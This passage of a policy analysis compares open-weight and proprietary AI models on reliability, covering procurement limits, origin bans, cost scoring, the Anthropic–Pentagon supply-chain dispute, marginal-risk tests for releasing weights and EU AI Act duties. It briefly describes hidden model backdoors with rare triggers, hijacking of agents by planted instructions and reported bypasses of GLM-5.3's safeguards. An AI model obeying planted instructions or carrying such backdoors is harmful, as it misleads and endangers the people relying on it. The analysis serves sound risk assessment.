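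The argument against a single limit for open-weight and proprietary models is that the same test result can mean different things for each. Attackers can practise on a private copy of an open-weight model, so its hijacking rate in a test may understate the danger. A proprietary model can change after the test without the customer's knowledge, so a good result may go out of date sooner. A single limit might also favour large vendors, which can afford to run long tests for many customers.

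These are better reasons to vary the test than to vary the limit. Testers who attack an open-weight product should get the weights in advance, as a real attacker would. A product built on a proprietary model needs more frequent checks for hidden changes. The limit can stay the same for both. The buyer can reduce the cost to small suppliers by running the test itself.

### Bans by origin or licence

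Some buyers would rather exclude certain models than test them. M-25-22 makes it federal policy to buy American and use as much US-made AI as the law allows. GSA's first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems". By August the agency had moved towards screening foreign ownership according to risk. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the change.

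*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that under the final clause, contractors need not pass the requirements on origin and foreign control down to subcontractors for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose training code and data are public along with their weights. It adds that models with only public weights do not get this exception. This excludes most of the leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

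An origin rule can guard against a hidden backdoor with a rare trigger, which an acceptance test will almost certainly miss. If the trigger appears in one task in 100,000, a test of 299 tasks has only a 0.3% chance of including it. CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 also suggest that a government's political rules can affect the code a model writes in ways its developer never intended. And a buyer may find it very hard to enforce a judgment against a developer in a country with a hostile government.

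But a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its ordinary errors. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, while the American Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the 2026 competition. A ban on Chinese weights could push users towards older American ones. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the newest models from five Chinese developers all had smaller functionality-security gaps than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Origin is also hard to establish, as Cursor's customers learned when the company's Composer 2 turned out to be built on Kimi.

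Suppliers made a related objection to GSA's June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since it promotes its own and sells chips that run others, but the point has some force. A Chinese company that hosts a model receives the customer's data, but it receives nothing if the customer runs the same weights on its own isolated servers.

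Licence rules have a similar problem. OMB lists open-source licences among the vendor practices that can reduce dependence on a single supplier, so having one may count in a bidder's favour. Outsiders can check public training data for tampering, but nobody can read all of it, and they cannot tell from it how often the model makes mistakes.

Banning models by origin makes sense where a backdoor would be catastrophic, such as in weapons or power grids, and where the buyer can trace which earlier models a model was built from. Elsewhere, a buyer would do better to require the supplier to name the base model, verify the file and run it where the developer has no access, and then to apply the same test it uses for any other model.

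### Scoring bids on total cost

Among products that meet the limit, a buyer can choose the one with the lowest total cost, including safeguards and expected losses. In the earlier example, flaws in generated code cost the shop an expected $50,000 a year at a 5% error rate and $40,000 at 4%. Suppose the model with the 5% error rate is open-weight, the other is proprietary, and they have the following invented costs.

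| Yearly cost | Open model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Hosting work, tests and filters | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected losses | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $90,000 |

The open model is $35,000 cheaper on fees alone, but only $15,000 cheaper once the shop counts all its costs. If the shop spends $10,000 on reviewers who halve the number of flaws that get through, the totals fall to $60,000 for the open model and $80,000 for the proprietary one. The gap widens to $20,000 because safeguards save more money on the model that makes more mistakes.

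This method's weakness is that it depends on a guess about how many security holes attackers will exploit. If they exploited 10% of the holes that reached the website, instead of the assumed 1%, the open model would cost $525,000 and the proprietary one $450,000. The two cost the same at 2.5%. A bidder could win by arguing for a rate that favors its model, so the buyer should set the rate before the bids come in and report the rate at which the ranking would flip. If that rate is close to the buyer's own estimate, the comparison does not settle which model costs less.

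Total cost also leaves out harm that the buyer does not pay for. If a thief copies the addresses of the shop's customers, the customers bear much of the loss, and their share may not show up in the shop's accounts at all. That is a reason to apply the limit on errors first and use cost only to choose among the products that pass.

### The vendor's control as a risk

A model that passes every test can still become unavailable if its vendor withdraws it or restricts its use, or if a government orders customers to stop using it. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how vendor restrictions and government orders can be connected.

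Anthropic refused to authorise the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The designation took effect immediately, though Anthropic told the court that the department also wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

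The Pentagon based its designation of Anthropic on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

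The central question in the appeals case was what counts as a supply-chain risk under a law that refers to sabotage and to someone who might "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority held that manipulating a system need not involve bad intentions, and that Anthropic's actions mattered rather than its motives. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion through deceptive means. She said the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce usage limits the department thinks unreasonable. These accounts come from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

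Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify designating Anthropic a supply risk. Every language model is somewhat unpredictable, though, so unpredictability alone would not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors.

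In support of the government, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military customer faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious practical concern, because an army that cannot tell whether a tool will work in an emergency has a reliability problem, whatever the supplier's motives. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic replies that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Pentagon could also have avoided the uncertainty by buying from another supplier.

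On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take it up. The September ruling stands for now. Meanwhile, civilian agencies can buy more Claude. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that in October GSA negotiated a 40% discount on their use of it. A contractor that works for both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may need different models for each.

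Open weights protect a deployer from part of this risk. A developer cannot switch off a model running on the deployer's own servers, so it would have to sue under the licence to stop a use it objects to. But open weights do not help against a government ban, as GSA's rules on foreign control show. A contractor that had built its product on a banned open model would still have to remove the model.

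The most direct protection is a substitute model from a different developer that has already passed the buyer's acceptance test, and Zava recommends keeping one ready to run. This doubles the cost of testing, but a deployer that looks for a replacement only after a ban or shutdown may have to skip the test.

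## Reliability in decisions to release model weights

A buyer can set a limit on errors in a contract, but a developer that posts its weights online has usually signed no contract with the people who download them. The release decision is therefore its last chance to control every copy. The usual test for that decision is marginal risk.

### A test built for misuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk to society "by intentional misuse", compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their test has six steps:

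1. Name the threat, including who the malicious actors are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because anyone can tune an open image model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

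In every step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework, the person using the model is the attacker, so the first step doesn't cover a programmer who asks for a login page and gets an insecure one. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that the framework cannot settle a release decision alone, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or consider the downsides of not releasing a model.

NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, sets three conditions for a marginal risk. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or less capable AI, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. A risk can meet these conditions without an attacker. But the report covers only "dual-use" models, which a presidential order defined by their potential to threaten security or public health, and it leaves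 out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are among those that invent package names most often.

NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them. One reason was that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

### The 2026 dispute

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, Nvidia and its allies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many teams can find and fix the weaknesses of open ones.

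Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had never called for a ban. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provided an example of this argument a few weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

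After Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, concluded that the release significantly strengthened malicious actors but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

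Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that even an accidental release of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, would have been "more or less fine". After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely kept to that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but was less sure that "fine" was the right word. One reason Lambert gives is that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from people who visited it in the Firefox browser, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit.

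Everyone in this dispute is mainly arguing about attackers, and none of this evidence measures how often GLM-5.3 makes mistakes for an honest user.

### Marginal risk for an honest adopter

When the concern is reliability, the user is an honest adopter who wants correct work. The test then compares the harmful errors this adopter would pass on when using the new model with those they would pass on without it.

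*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, partly addresses reliability. It separates accidents from misuse and names two kinds of accident that open release makes worse. Further training on harmless data can erode a model's safety training, and a flaw in a few popular base models can spread to many products at once. But the framework's "red lines", the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control, and none covers ordinary mistakes.

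Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to reduce the danger of shared flaws, because adopters customise them, which makes their systems more varied. Both effects are plausible. Customisation helps only if it changes the faulty behaviour, and training a model to follow a team's house style probably won't stop it from writing code that is vulnerable to log injection.

#### Adopters who would use a proprietary model

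Releasing a model's weights raises risk if the model makes more mistakes than the one it replaces. Judging by the 2026 hijacking competition, an adopter who switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to the open-weight Kimi K2 took on almost ten times the hijacking risk, an increase that withholding Kimi's weights would have prevented. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Kimi K2 reduced the risk.

If a developer withholds the weights but sells access to the same model, an adopter may use the developer's service instead. The model's own errors stay the same. The adopter avoids faults introduced by other hosts and gets corrections automatically, but can no longer freeze the model at one version or repair it.

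#### Adopters who would use an older open model

Some organisations must run models on their own machines because they cannot send their data outside. If a developer withholds the weights of a new model, these organisations keep using an older one. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was far easier to hijack than US frontier models. In 2026, GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack that CAISI tried. The two tests were different, but an organisation that moved from R1 to GLM-5.2 probably became safer.

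Withholding weights raises risk most clearly in this case. But releasing them benefits only those who upgrade, and newer versions sometimes lack a protection that older ones had.

#### Adopters who would use no model

If a charity builds a donation page with a free model and would otherwise have collected cheques by post, every flaw in the page is one that the model's release added. If the charity would otherwise have hired a programmer, the right comparison is with the mistakes the programmer would have made, and the release might have added no extra flaws.

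#### Adding the groups together

Most releases attract all three groups, so the size of each group matters as much as the error rates. In a hypothetical example, adopters use a new open model to write a million functions a year, and 5% of the functions have a security flaw. The rate is 4% for the proprietary alternative and 8% for the older open model.

| What adopters would otherwise do | Change in flaws per function | Functions, case 1 | Change in flaws, case 1 | Functions, case 2 | Change in flaws, case 2 |
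|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the proprietary model | +1 point | 300,000 | +3,000 | 300,000 | +3,000 |
| Use the older open model | −3 points | 500,000 | −15,000 | 400,000 | −12,000 |
| Write no code | +5 points | 200,000 | +10,000 | 300,000 | +15,000 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | −2,000 | 1,000,000 | +6,000 |

The same model lowers the number of flaws in one case and raises it in the other because a tenth of the use comes from a different group. At these error rates, a release lowers the total number of flaws when three times the older-model share is greater than the proprietary share plus five times the no-code share.

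Developers rarely know these shares. They could ask large customers or use traffic data from routing services, which at least shows which open models people are leaving. A developer that cannot estimate the shares should give a range instead of picking the baseline that makes its model look best.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers using inconsistent baselines for marginal risk, so that total risk can rise unnoticed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging each open release only by comparison with the last one. Growth in use creates the same problem for reliability. If every new open model halves the error rate and triples the amount of code people generate, each release looks like an improvement, but the number of flaws grows by half each time and is about five times as high after four releases.

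### Leaving reliability to the buyer

One position is that buyers are responsible for dealing with a model's errors, so developers should not consider errors when deciding whether to release its weights. The buyer knows the task, chooses the host and can test the finished product, and a developer cannot predict how people will use its model.

The position is right about the final check, but it has two weaknesses. First, much of the harm falls on people who never chose the model, so a buyer can accept a risk that others will bear.

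The second is duplicated testing. Measuring the flaw rate for one type of weakness to within about five percentage points takes up to 400 independent tasks, so covering the 31 types in CWEval would take about 12,400. If a thousand deployers each did this, they would run 12.4 million tests to get results the developer could have published after running 12,400. If the developer published its scores, each deployer would still have to test its own product, but it could concentrate on the weaknesses where those scores were poor.

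Kapoor and colleagues note that no settled norms divide responsibility for safety between the developer and the user of an open model. They recommend that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others. Without such a statement, each party can assume that the other has taken a given measure.

### A duty to disclose

A second position is that developers should publish what they know about a model's errors when they release the model. Publishing takes little extra work if they have already run the tests, and it doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

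Attackers can already measure an open model's weaknesses on their own copy, which weakens the objection that publishing a list of them would guide attackers. The list mostly informs people who lack the time or skill to take those measurements. The accidental publication of Churilov's list of shared package names led to no measurable rise in registrations, though the test could have detected only a large one. A developer can still hold back a working attack until it has a fix.

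A more serious objection is that developers will choose tests that flatter their models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked much closer to proprietary models on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks than on CAISI's. Disclosure is therefore much more useful if an outside body sets the tests, or if developers publish enough detail for others to repeat them.

Published scores may also no longer apply once adopters compress the model or train it further. Developers can test the compressed versions they publish, but anyone who modifies a model has to test it again.

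These arguments also apply to proprietary models. If only open-weight developers had to report faults, their models would look worse simply because of the reporting.

### Delaying the weights

The third position is that a high error rate can justify withholding the weights, mainly because release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. UK AISI similarly points out that developers who release weights permanently lose controls such as monitoring and the power to withdraw the model.

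The irreversibility of releasing weights matters less for reliability than for misuse, because honest adopters benefit from switching to a corrected version, while criminals have reason to keep an old copy with weak safeguards. Honest adopters only need to hear about the new version and be able to install it. In practice many don't switch, as the heavy use of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 after the release of V3.2 showed.

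In the first case of the invented example, releasing the model prevents 2,000 flaws a year, so a two-week delay would add about 77 flaws. Suppose the developer could use those two weeks to cut the flaw rate from 5% to 4.8%. If it instead released the model at once and published the correction two weeks later, only adopters who upgraded would benefit. If 30% of use stayed on the first version, that version would add 600 avoidable flaws in the following year, far more than the 77 from the delay. Within a year, the delay would prevent more flaws than it adds if more than about 4% of use would never move to the corrected version.

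A long delay is harder to defend. Waiting a year for the same correction would forgo a reduction of 2,000 flaws, and by then better models would probably exist. In the second case, where the release adds flaws, waiting is better by this calculation, but the developer would need good evidence that the release would add flaws. Delay on reliability grounds therefore makes sense for a specific, serious defect that the developer can fix in weeks, such as an agent obeying nearly every planted instruction. Delaying a release until an open model matches the best proprietary one makes little sense.

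Z.ai's delay shows that a short pause is commercially possible, although the company's concern was misuse. Two weeks would be enough for most of the automated tests described in earlier sections. A developer can also offer hosted access during the delay, so outsiders can find errors while the developer can still correct every copy.

#### Whether outsiders will repair the defects

The signatories of Nvidia's letter would reply that openness is itself the remedy, and there is some evidence for this. An engineer working on vLLM traced most of Kimi K2's failed tool calls to faults that Moonshot then fixed. Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues reduced the rate of invented package names in DeepSeek's small coding models with a method that requires access to the weights. Outsiders can also find faults in a proprietary model, but only the vendor can fix the model.

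Open weights make repairs easier to find and test but harder to deliver. A vendor that corrects a proprietary model reaches every customer at once, whereas a repaired copy of an open-weight model helps only those who download it, and the original stays available under its better-known name. This delivery problem is a stronger reason to create a way to tell adopters about repairs than to withhold the model.

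#### Whether unreliable models are safer in criminal hands

Another reply is that an error-prone model is also less useful to attackers, so its weights pose less danger. Unreliable models do struggle with long attacks. In UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled.

But attackers can tolerate errors better than honest users can. An attacker sees at once whether a break-in worked and can discard the failures. A method with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. UK AISI puts the cost of one long attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so repeats are affordable. A shop that unknowingly publishes one insecure login page in ten can't discard its failures, because it doesn't know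 which pages are insecure. Even if errors did hold attackers back, they would still harm the people who adopt these models.

### Release conditions aimed at reliability

Disclosure and a short delay for serious defects would be more useful if developers agreed on what to publish. Five conditions cover most of what adopters need.

| Condition | What the developer provides | Who does it already |
|---|---|---|
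| Security scores per weakness | Flaw rates for each type of weakness and programming language, and hijacking rates for each type of attack | OpenAI reports hijacking rates for its proprietary models. For open models, per-weakness scores come mostly from outside researchers |
| Regression report | Every test on which the new version does worse than the one it replaces | No well-known example among open-weight developers |
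| Reference settings | The precision, template, sampling settings and software behind the published scores | Z.ai, in part |
| Verifier for hosts | A test that any host can run to compare its copy with the developer's | Moonshot |
| Defect notice channel | An address for reports and a public list of known defects, affected versions and fixes | No well-known example among open-weight developers |

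The first two conditions work together, because a buyer who reads only an average score would not know to check for a protection that the new version has lost.

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 is an example of partial disclosure. For the coding benchmark SWE-Marathon, it lists the agent software version, temperature, output limit and context window size. Z.ai also discloses that it replaced an anti-cheating check that could reject valid solutions. These details let others try to reproduce the score, but they are not a full specification for serving the model.

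The notice channel would do the most to offset the fact that a release can't be undone. Each notice should identify the affected files by their cryptographic hashes, so that hosts can check automatically whether they are serving any of them. The channel would also give adopters somewhere to report problems they find. Manufacturers will need such an address if the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report a model's vulnerabilities.

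The duties should depend on how widely people use a model, as well as on its size or ability. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier to spare the rest of the open ecosystem, which is reasonable for bioweapons. But a small coding model with millions of downloads can introduce more flaws into products than a frontier model that few organisations can afford to run. A student who posts an experimental model should only have to label it as experimental.

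### What the EU AI Act asks and exempts

The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers who release general-purpose models, though it partly exempts open models. Article 53 sets four basic duties. Article 55 adds more for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Duty | Proprietary model | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
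|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

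The exemption is a problem for reliability because it removes the duty to inform companies that build on the model, which is the duty closest to the disclosure that adopters need. The Act's reasoning is that the developer has already made the relevant information public, since a qualifying model must come with its weights and with public information on its architecture and use. That information does not have to include an error rate, and although adopters can examine the weights, they have no right to the developer's test results.

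The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, as well as published weights. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users, or if the developer charges for the model. Developers of many open-weight models with custom terms therefore have the same duties as developers of proprietary models.

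The largest open models may also lose the exemption because of the compute used to train them, though developers often publish too little to tell. The duties that then apply focus on dangers other than insecure code. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Insecure code that spreads through thousands of products might count as a systemic risk under the Act's broad definition, but no rule specifically requires anyone to assess it. The duty to report serious incidents is the closest equivalent to a defect notice, but the reports go to regulators, not adopters.

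Companies that modify an open model can take on duties of their own. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model if its further training used more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's figure for Composer 2 implies that its own training used roughly three times as much compute as training the Kimi base did. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would probably be its provider in the EU. Because Cursor sells Composer 2 as a proprietary product, it would then have to give companies that build on the model the information that qualifying open-source developers can leave out.
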